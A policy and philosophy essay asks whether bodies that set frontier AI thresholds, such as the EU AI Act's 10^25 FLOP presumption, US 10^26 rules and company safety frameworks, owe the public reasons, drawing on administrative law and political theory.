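# Do bodies that set frontier AI thresholds owe the public reasons?

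## Thresholds, public reasons and arbitrary decisions

Thresholds for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day) are numerical cut-offs that decide which models face extra duties. The best-known example is in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer then takes on obligations that developers of smaller models do not have. Legislatures, regulators, expert panels and companies can all set or revise such cut-offs, and "threshold-setting body" here means any of them.

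Political philosophers and administrative lawyers have long argued about when officials owe people an explanation for their decisions. A frontier AI threshold is an awkward case because it is technical, rests partly on guesswork, and does not name the people or companies it affects.

### Compute thresholds and evaluation thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. For frontier AI, that quantity is usually the size of the training run or the result of a test.

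A compute threshold is a cut-off stated as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on a large body of data and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, and each pass adds to the total. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take about 53,000 of them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, excluding staff and assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic.

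An evaluation threshold is a cut-off defined by a result on tests of what a model can do, such as how well it finds security holes in software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these capability thresholds. Most existing ones belong to companies. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

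Compute thresholds and capability thresholds suit different jobs. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these relationships is exact, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. Test results measure capability, which is more closely related to risk, but nobody can have them until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can estimate compute while still drawing up the budget. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, and capability as the trigger for safety measures.

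### Why regulators draw a sharp line

The EU puts a model trained with 1 percent less than 10^25 FLOP in a different legal class from one trained with 1 percent more, though nothing changes inside a model at that threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate a 2 percent gap is about five days' growth.

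According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the developer of a general-purpose model below the threshold still has some duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. If the model is above the threshold, the developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can challenge the classification by trying to show that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. A company's evaluation threshold instead determines when the company needs adequate safeguards in place to go ahead, which it does only if the model exceeds the threshold.

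Regulators use thresholds instead of matching duties to each model's danger, mostly because they can't measure the danger of a new model reliably or early enough. A threshold based on something countable lets a developer know in advance whether the rules apply, lets an outsider such as a cloud provider check the developer's claim, and spares everyone else the paperwork. Other areas of law also use thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues cite the $250 billion in assets at which a US bank becomes "systemically important" and the 45 million monthly users at which an online platform faces closer scrutiny in the EU. They concede that most risks vary continuously while thresholds do not, and they defend thresholds as imperfect but necessary.

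The jump in duties at a threshold can be made smaller. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest tiered duties and exemptions for small firms and for models that turn out to be harmless. But a rule with three tiers has more thresholds than a rule with one, and each threshold needs a number.

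### Four things to explain

A body that sets a threshold makes several choices, and a demand for reasons could concern any of them. Heim and Koessler divide the task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to identify those models by, what value of the metric to use, and what to require of models above it.

One question is why there is a threshold at all. This is fairly easy to answer with the reasons given in the last few paragraphs.

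Another question is why the threshold uses this metric. Here a body has real alternatives to argue against. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus in the literature, with some researchers in favour of compute thresholds, some against, and some willing to accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk. The case for the metric can also weaken over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how a model's abilities have come to depend more on reinforcement learning (a later kind of training) and on the computing power the model uses while answering, both of which fall outside the initial training run.

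Choosing a metric includes deciding which computation to count. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the AI Act, includes the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. If fine-tuning adds 14 percent to a main run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the Act's 10^25 threshold only if fine-tuning counts.

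Heim and Koessler offer the right sort of reasons for choosing the number itself, but those reasons are imprecise. A threshold set too low catches harmless models, one set too high misses dangerous ones, and it is highly uncertain how much risk goes with how much compute. Such reasons can rule out 10^20 or 10^30, but they can't justify choosing 1.0 × 10^25 over 1.1 × 10^25.

The last thing to explain is why the body did or did not revise the threshold. Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Evidence that models just above it are safe is a reason to raise it, and so is cheaper hardware, which brings smaller firms over the threshold. The European Commission has a legal duty to amend the EU threshold "when necessary" (European Commission, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming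 test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Leaving a threshold unchanged is also a decision, but it need not produce any document for people to read or contest.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who dislike a threshold tend to call it arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo, who support thresholds, partly agree, remarking that there is something inherently arbitrary about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. But "arbitrary" has at least three meanings, and the speed limit can illustrate all of them.

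Suppose an official sets a speed limit at 65 because she saw that number on a passing bus. She never considered what speed limits are for, and she would have chosen 650 just as readily. Her decision is arbitrary in the sense that she had no reason for it.

Now suppose that she studied crash records and travel times, and that they gave her good grounds to rule out 40 and 90 and settle on the mid-sixties, but no grounds to prefer 65 to 66. She picks 65 because drivers need some number on the sign. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2017) distinguishes between first-order and second-order reasons. A first-order reason is a reason to choose one option over the other available options. A second-order reason is a reason to choose some option, even if none has better support than the rest. The official has first-order reasons for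 the mid-sixties but only a second-order reason for 65, so her choice of the exact figure is arbitrary in the sense that it lacks a first-order reason. Vermeule's rough test for such cases is to imagine the choice reversed. If she had picked 66, a critic could have made the same complaint. He argues that courts should not treat such a decision as arbitrary in the legal sense, because they would be asking for a further reason that does not exist.

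In a third version, the official has a strong study showing that 65 is clearly better than 66, but no court, legislature or voter can make her disclose it, and she can change the limit tomorrow without explanation. Her limit is well founded, but it is still arbitrary in an older political sense, because she is answerable to no one for it.

A threshold can be arbitrary in the second sense without being arbitrary in the third, and vice versa. A body that answers to parliament and the courts can set a number with no first-order reason behind it, and a body that answers to nobody can set one that is perfectly calculated. So the fact that 10^25 is a round number is evidence about whether the threshold is arbitrary in the second sense, but not in the third.

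### Having, recording, showing and publishing reasons

Being answerable involves giving reasons to somebody. A "duty to give reasons" may mean any of four duties, which impose different burdens and protect against different failures.

- The duty to have reasons concerns the decision itself. The body must actually weigh considerations that bear on the choice.
- The duty to record reasons requires it to write them down at the time, which makes it harder to invent better ones later.
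- The duty to show reasons to a reviewer requires it to put them before someone with authority to check them, such as a court, an auditor or a legislative committee, if necessary in confidence.
- The duty to publish reasons requires a statement of reasons, meaning a published text that says why the body decided as it did, which anyone may read.

A body can meet any of the first three duties without publishing anything. It can also fail to meet the first while publishing respectable reasons that played no part in its decision, so a published statement is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it may seem.

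American administrative law shows how closely the duty to give reasons can be linked to the duty not to act arbitrarily. Federal agencies must give reasons that connect the facts they found to the policy they chose, and courts set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious", as Vermeule explains. Those reasons are addressed to a judge, and Vermeule treats the wider public as a separate audience. In a passage from his article quoted by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, he lists the need to justify decisions to officials in other branches "and to the general public".

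Whether a body gives its reasons to the public or only to a judge can matter in practice. When the US Department of Energy planned a laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Lawrence Livermore, opponents sued because they thought it had neglected the risk of a terrorist attack. Vermeule observes that because the court's decision was a public record, terrorists could presumably learn something from it about the department's risk model, and that this knowledge might raise or lower the chance of an attack. Showing the same analysis only to a judge, in private, would avoid this problem.

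### General rules and individual decisions

The EU system contains both general rules, which apply to everyone who meets a description, and individual decisions, which concern a named party. The 10^25 rule is general, but the European Commission can also designate a particular model as one with systemic risk, and a developer who contests the rule's presumption is asking for a judgement about its own model.

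A speed limit is a general rule, while a speeding ticket is an individual decision. A driver who gets a ticket has something to lose, and she may have evidence the police lack, such as that the radar misread her speed or that her brother was driving. No one can contest the limit itself this way, because it involves no finding about any driver. A compute threshold looks similar. It involves no finding that any company has built a dangerous model, and many of the models it will one day cover do not exist when a legislature adopts it. If the point of giving reasons is to let people defend their rights when an official decides about them, the duty to give reasons doesn't seem to apply to thresholds.

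That picture fits AI less well than it fits roads. Millions of people drive, but according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A legislator choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 could have made a fair guess at which companies the rule would affect. The group may not stay small, since Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months. But at the time of drafting, the generally worded rule applied in effect to a rather specific group. A duty owed only to named parties would also leave out the people the threshold is supposed to protect, since someone harmed by a model just under the threshold has never been party to any decision about that model.

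### The four positions

The disagreement about what threshold-setting bodies owe runs between four positions.

- A body owes public reasons to everyone subject to its threshold, because it exercises power over all of them whether or not it names them.
- A body owes reasons only to the people whom a decision singles out, and a general rule singles out nobody.
- A body needs good reasons for having a line and for putting it in a certain range, but within that range it may pick the exact number without a reason to prefer it to its neighbours.
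- Experts who set thresholds may have to justify themselves to a reviewer but should not have to publish their reasons, because publication can distort their judgement or put dangerous information in the wrong hands.

Some of these positions are compatible. A person can accept that nobody will ever justify choosing 10^25 over 1.1 × 10^25 and still insist that the body publish its reasons for using compute. Someone who wants experts to deliberate in private may also want a court to read the whole file.

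## What bodies setting AI thresholds must explain and have explained

What a threshold-setting body must explain depends mostly on what kind of body it is. The EU's legislature must give reasons for its laws, American legislatures and presidents mostly need not, and companies' obligations come from a mixture of voluntary promises and recent statutes. The explanations these bodies have published correspond only loosely to what the law requires. Most explain the choice of metric or the general danger, and few explain the specific number.

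### The AI Act's own reasons

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, put the 10^25 presumption into Article 51 of the AI Act. Article 296 of the EU Treaty requires them to state the reasons for their legal acts, which they do in recitals, the numbered passages before the articles.

Recital 111, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act website, gives roughly the following argument for this threshold. Systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. People may understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release. When the Act came into force, training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Legislators should therefore set an initial compute threshold.

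These are reasons for having a threshold and for stating it in compute. The recital also sets a standard for judging any threshold, which is that it should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. But it doesn't mention 10^25, and the same wording would work if the legislature had chosen 10^24 or 10^26.

The recital does explain why the number should change. It defines high capability relative to the best current models, which keep improving while 10^25 stays fixed. A threshold that covered the leading models in 2023 could cover many ordinary ones a few years later, even if it was right when it was set. So the recital calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with tests of capability.

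### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 without a separate regime for general-purpose models. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, France pressed for one while it chaired the Council in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. Parliament added a tiered regime to its position in June 2023. That December, negotiators reconciled the two versions and agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models, with lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

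*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes this as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied subjects of the negotiations. The systemic-risk category owed much to the Commission and to proposals from Spain, which then held the Council presidency. The threshold number probably came from them too, but the public can't easily check, because EU institutions hold these three-way talks in private and publish no transcript.

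What the public got was an account from the Commission after the event. The negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023, and a question-and-answer document followed on 11 December, which survives in a copy as EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One of its questions is why 10^25 is an appropriate threshold. The answer has three parts:

- The threshold captures the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini".
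- Nobody yet understands the capabilities of models above it well enough, and they could pose systemic risks, so extra obligations for their providers are reasonable.
- Compute is a first proxy, and the number can go up or down as people get better at measuring capability or as a given level of performance comes to need less computing power.

This is the most direct official explanation of the number. Officials had a group of models in mind and wanted a figure that would include them. That may or may not be enough to justify 10^25 over nearby figures, but it does address the number as well as the metric.

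TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, from the same days, complicates that account. It covers a Commission briefing for journalists after the deal. Officials suggested the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models. They also claimed, according to TechCrunch, that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to any existing model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini. Techzine covered the same briefing in *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* and complained that it was completely unclear whom the stricter rules were for.

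Both accounts can be true. Whoever proposed 10^25 may have chosen it with GPT-4 in mind, and the legislators may have accepted it without asking which models it would cover. The Commission's explanation would then accurately describe why someone proposed the number but be a poor guide to why the Parliament and the Council adopted it. The Commission takes part in the talks, but only the Parliament and the Council pass the law.

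By early 2025 the explanation had become more general. Another set of questions and answers, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the threshold is meant to capture "the most advanced models" but names none of them. It adds that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros by current estimates, and that a handful of companies develop them. Heim and Koessler's estimate is lower because it covers only computing. The document also acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach or the software that developers build around them.

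The change in wording affects how the explanation can be tested. "It captures GPT-4" was true in 2023 and will stay true unless the threshold rises above GPT-4, but "it captures the most advanced models" needs checking every year, because a threshold that also captures a great many other models no longer singles out the most advanced.

### The power to change the number

The Commission would meet its duty to keep the threshold up to date by adopting a delegated act, which changes details of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states and then send the act to Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission normally also puts a draft online for four weeks of public comment and attaches an explanatory memorandum to the final text. The treaty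 duty to state reasons also applies to delegated acts.

A revised threshold would therefore come with much more explanation than the original did. The Commission might raise the number, and it has also mentioned adding further thresholds alongside it. But these procedures apply only when the Commission proposes a change, not if it leaves the threshold at 10^25.

The Commission has not changed the threshold so far. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Industry lobbyists have asked for a threshold of 10^26.

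In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had given lower priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis relied on an account of an internal note seen by the news service MLex, so the public learned even of the planned review through a leak. Two months later, Bertuzzi described the threshold as based on technology from two and a half years earlier. He presented the question as a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable.

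The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. In the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still has the 10^25 threshold and is not marked as amended. There was no public sign of a change by late November either. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes that month's meetings of the AI Board, where member states sit, and of the Act's Advisory Forum. Both bodies reviewed technological developments, but he does not list the threshold among the topics of either meeting. Outside pressure had also moved to other matters. An open letter that Uuk summarises asked EU leaders for full enforcement of the rules and the capacity to check developers' claims, including how much compute they had used.

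The Act also creates a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which can advise on which models pose systemic risk and alert the Commission to a dangerous model that the threshold misses. Its members took office only in June 2026, so they had no part in choosing 10^25. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they met in Brussels on 23 November 2026 to plan their first work, on evaluations, manipulation, loss of control, and cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The compute threshold isn't on that list, though members can propose topics. The panel could publish reasons for keeping or changing the threshold, either at the Commission's request or on its own initiative.

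### A second EU number, and how consultation changed it

A second, lower compute threshold is used in applying the Act, and its history is easier to follow. The Act applies its basic duties to "general-purpose" models but gives no compute figure for them. The Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines, which explain how it interprets the law and do not bind the courts.

Before issuing its final guidelines in July, the European Commission published a working paper and held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, and the final guidelines raised this to 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Since both texts are public, anyone can see the tenfold increase.

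The European Commission gave a reason for the final figure in its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, stating that 10^23 corresponds to the compute developers typically use to train models with one billion parameters on large datasets. The one billion comes from recital 98 of the Act, under which models of at least that size, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general-purpose. So the Commission converted the legislature's parameter count into compute.

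The conversion leaves a lot of room. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a model with a billion parameters:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 17 trillion tokens. The same calculation with the draft's 10^22 gives 1.7 trillion. Both are very large datasets, so the FAQ's explanation fits the number the Commission dropped about as well as the one it kept. The explanation does rule out 10^19 and 10^26, whereas recital 111 doesn't narrow the choice of 10^25 even that much.

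The Commission also softened this threshold. A model above 10^23 may fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a model below it may fall inside. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The FAQ explains that most fine-tuning therefore escapes the obligations, but a threshold of a quarter or a half might have had much the same effect.

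This consultation could not change the 10^25 threshold, because guidelines can't amend an article of the Act. Neither could the Code of Practice, which shows developers how to comply. Independent experts drafted the Code with nearly 1,000 participants, but the European Commission says it was not meant to update the thresholds in Article 51. The widest public discussions of the EU's rules for these models therefore excluded the most disputed number in those rules.

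### The Joint Research Centre's studies

On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, released six studies of general-purpose AI by outside experts. One is *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. Two others propose ways of deciding whether a model is general-purpose and whether a modified model counts as new. The other three cover how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can contribute, and how to take account of a model's reach.

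These studies are the longest and most technically detailed official reasoning about the EU's thresholds. But they are not a statement of reasons, because outside experts wrote them and the Commission can follow them, ignore them or use them in part without saying which it has done. The Joint Research Centre says the studies informed the July guidelines and are expected to inform later policy.

The timing of the studies also limits their use. The experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025, but the consultation on the guidelines closed in May 2025, so people had to comment on the draft figure of 10^22 without the finished studies. The gap is much wider for 10^25, since the studies came out 22 months after the political deal. They can't show why negotiators chose that threshold, though they may become the basis for a new one.

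### The United States: presidential and export-control thresholds

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was ten times the EU's figure, and no publicly known model had reached it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions. The order contains no explanation of either number or of the thousandfold gap between them.

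Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that makes a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, which courts can then review. But in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency under the Act. Out of respect for the separation of powers, the Court required an express statement from Congress before it would review a president's decisions under the Act. A president can therefore set an AI threshold without explaining it, or can choose to explain it in an order or a speech.

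More demanding procedures applied to the number once a department took it up. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a regulation to put the reporting duty into effect, published its reasoning with the proposal and gave the public 30 days to comment. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

Commerce used 10^26 again that same month, in a rule known as the AI diffusion framework. The rule restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least that much compute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had exempted export controls from the normal rulemaking procedure and the usual court review. The department used this exemption to issue the rule before taking comments.

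Even so, the department published a long preamble, in which it argued that the most advanced models could help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. The rule left out models whose weights anyone could already download, since controlling their export would achieve little. The department therefore explained its purposes more fully than the president had, though it had no ordinary duty to explain itself to the public. It justified controlling frontier models better than it justified starting at 10^26. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

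### American states

State legislatures adopted the 10^26 threshold that the federal government had used. American legislatures generally have no legal duty to give reasons for a statute, so any explanation comes from hearings, sponsors' statements and advisory reports.

Under California's constitution, a governor who vetoes a bill returns it with any objections, but a governor who signs one doesn't have to provide anything comparable. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on models that had used more than 10^26 operations and had cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message he objected to the threshold itself, arguing that a law about the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses 10^26 again.

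The California report by Bommasani and colleagues came in between and gave legislators a public defence of thresholds in general. SB 53 also narrowed the effect of the 10^26 threshold by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

SB 53 has a procedure for revisiting its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the legislature whether to update terms such as "frontier model". The statute lists what the department has to consider:

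- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it;
- how simple it is to work this out;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Most of these concern whether a threshold is workable. Only the general instruction to assess the evidence covers how dangerous the models above and below it are.

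The Californian department has to report every year, even when it recommends no change to the threshold, but it can't change the threshold itself. The legislature can ignore its advice without saying why. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its own threshold and doesn't have to report when it decides not to.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. Under the version the legislature passed that June, a model had to exceed this figure and cost more than $100 million in compute to be covered. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Bills in New York come with a sponsor's memorandum, which has a section headed "Justification". There the sponsor makes the case for the bill as a whole, and can do so well without defending any number in it.

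The repeated use of 10^26 may itself be a reason to adopt it. A state that uses the same figure as its neighbours spares developers from tracking several, and SB 53 directs the department to look at thresholds elsewhere, presumably for this purpose. But agreement among legislatures is weak evidence that the number measures danger well if each took it from the last, and the figure was first used in an executive order that gave no reason for it.

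### Companies and the Seoul commitments

Companies have explicitly and publicly promised to explain their thresholds, while most of the governments discussed here have not. Sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The thresholds should come with "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and specific examples of intolerable situations.

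The promise, which no regulator enforces, has exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should then share the details with trusted parties such as its home government. Under the four duties set out earlier, the signatories promised to publish their reasons where they safely could and to show the rest to a reviewer.

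The explanations that followed mostly describe a method. Google DeepMind says it looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then asks what minimum capabilities the model would need for each. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and lists the company's criteria for choosing which risks to track. Readers can work out from these documents why there is a threshold for biological weapons but not for, say, bad legal advice. It is harder to work out why the biological threshold is set at one level of skill rather than a slightly lower one.

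Few companies state their thresholds as numbers, and those that do differ in how much they explain. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a number whose purpose outsiders can check. The company would test a model each time its "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and it would design the tests to give warning while the model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because four is less than six, a model that passed one test should not have been able to reach that level before the next, and the same would be true of a fivefold interval but not a tenfold one.

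xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 has a different kind of number. The company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous requests. The framework presents this as a criterion for acceptable risk and doesn't derive it from an estimate of how much harm would follow at one in 20 or one in 50.

Outside assessments have found these frameworks thin. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published since Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. Almost none had stated the probability of harm it would accept, known as a quantitative risk tolerance, or named the capabilities at which it would pause development. The criteria cover far more than explanations, so the scores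 don't measure compliance with that one sentence of the Seoul text, but a missing risk tolerance bears directly on it. A company that has never said how much risk it accepts can describe how it chose a threshold, but it can't show that the threshold keeps the risk at the level it wanted.

Some of what companies promised in Seoul has since entered the law. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to "describe and justify" how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, including the capability levels they use. They send this to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for general-purpose AI, and the public may see only a summary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions for trade secrets and security. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change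 within 30 days. Companies must therefore give public reasons for moving a threshold, while California's legislature can change the law's own 10^26 threshold without explanation.

### Duties and explanations side by side

| Body | Number | Duty to explain | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament and Council, AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Treaty duty to state reasons | Recital 111 covers the metric and the need for updates. The Commission later said that the number captured GPT-4 and likely Gemini |
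| European Commission, power to amend the Act's threshold | No change by late November 2026 | Consultation and stated reasons for an amendment, none for leaving the number alone | No statement of reasons for keeping 10^25. Six outside studies published in October 2025 |
| European Commission, guidelines (2025) | 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, up from 10^22 in the draft | Little formal duty, since the guidelines do not bind | Typical compute for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset |
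| US president, Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | None under the Administrative Procedure Act | None in the order for either number |
| US Department of Commerce, export rule (2025, since withdrawn) | 10^26 operations | Exempt from ordinary rulemaking procedure | Preamble on weapons and cyber risks |
| California legislature, SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None for the legislature. Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 2027 | Advisory report defending thresholds in general |
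| New York legislature, RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | None for the statute | Sponsor's memorandum for the bill as a whole |
| Companies that signed the Seoul commitments (2024) | Mostly descriptions of capabilities, with few numbers | Voluntary promise to explain. SB 53 adds a published justification for material changes by large developers | Methods and threat scenarios, rarely a derivation of the exact level |

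## The view that everyone subject to a threshold is owed reasons

California's legislature could adopt its 10^26 threshold without explaining it to anyone, while the EU's legislature had to state reasons for the law that contains 10^25. People who think that threshold-setting bodies owe reasons to everyone prefer the EU's practice, and would prefer it even if no treaty required it. Their case combines ideas from several writers and runs roughly as follows:

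1. A body that makes binding rules acts in the name of the people who live under them.
2. If those people cannot question what the body does, it dominates them, however well it behaves.
3. They cannot question a rule effectively unless the body publishes its reasons.
4. The body therefore owes them published reasons, even if the rule affects nobody's individual legal rights.

*Public Conception of Political Authority* contrasts officials who act "in our name" with officials who only act "for us". A trustee who invests a child's savings acts for the child, who need not understand the investments. Citizens share responsibility for rules that officials make in their name, and those rules count as the citizens' own only if they reflect the citizens' perspective. It would be strange to hold a citizen partly responsible for a threshold that let a dangerous model through if she could not find out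 why her representatives chose that threshold.

This reasoning applies to more people than those the threshold regulates. The AI Act puts its extra duties on developers, but everyone in the EU lives under the Act and relies on it for protection.

The requirement to publish the reasons is the hardest part of the argument to defend. People can object to a threshold without knowing the reasons for it, as industry lobbyists have done, but they can't show that the body went wrong by its own standards. The Commission said in 2023 that 10^25 would capture GPT-4 and probably Gemini, and anyone with an estimate of the compute behind those models can check that. If the real reason had been that one government would accept no lower number, the estimate would be irrelevant. Still, a parliamentary committee could see the reasons in private and check them on everyone's behalf. Writers who defend a general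 duty to explain answer this objection differently because they disagree about what is wrong with unexplained power.

### Respect for people who can reason

The Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw thinks withholding reasons is wrong because it fails to respect people. In *Reasoned Administration* (2007), he complains that American and European lawyers treat reasons as a tool for helping people decide whether to sue and helping judges decide cases. A right to reasons based on these uses disappears wherever there is no hearing or lawsuit for it to serve.

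Mashaw instead starts from the philosopher John Gardner's idea that rational beings need reasons for what they do if their lives are to make sense to them. Officials who coerce people without giving reasons treat them as objects of the law. "Authority without reason is literally dehumanizing", Mashaw writes. People who never go to court are as rational as litigants, so on his account the right to reasons extends to general rules.

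Following the sociologist Max Weber, he also argues that unelected officials get their legitimacy mainly from knowing things that others don't. The officials' explanation is an outsider's only evidence that they used this knowledge. If the Commission replaced 10^25 with another number, it could hardly say that voters had picked the new one, so it would have to justify the change by telling people what it knew about AI models.

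This second argument fits the Commission better than a legislature. Mashaw rejects theories of democracy based on the will of the electorate only where unelected officials make the decision, and California's legislators can reply that they were elected.

The German philosopher Rainer Forst does not exempt elected bodies. In *The Right to Justification* (English translation 2012), he argues that every person, regardless of citizenship, has a basic moral right to adequate reasons for the actions, rules and institutions that affect them. Those reasons must be reciprocal, which means that nobody may claim for themselves what they deny to others, or simply assume that others share their values and interests. They must also be general, which means that everyone affected could share them. A company that lobbies for a threshold just above its own largest model, and opposes the same favour for a rival,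 fails the test of reciprocity.

### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit is concerned with freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he discusses the slave of a kindly master. The master never interferes but could start at any time, so the slave lives at his mercy. Pettit calls this domination, which he defines as a capacity to interfere in someone's choices on an arbitrary basis. Power is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A body that sets a sensible threshold but answers to nobody is in the same position as the kindly master.

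Pettit argues that elections alone don't remove this problem, because a majority can neglect a minority and officials can drift from what anybody wanted. People also need to be able to contest particular decisions. Published reasons give them grounds to examine, but contesting a decision also requires a way to object and a forum that will hear the objection fairly.

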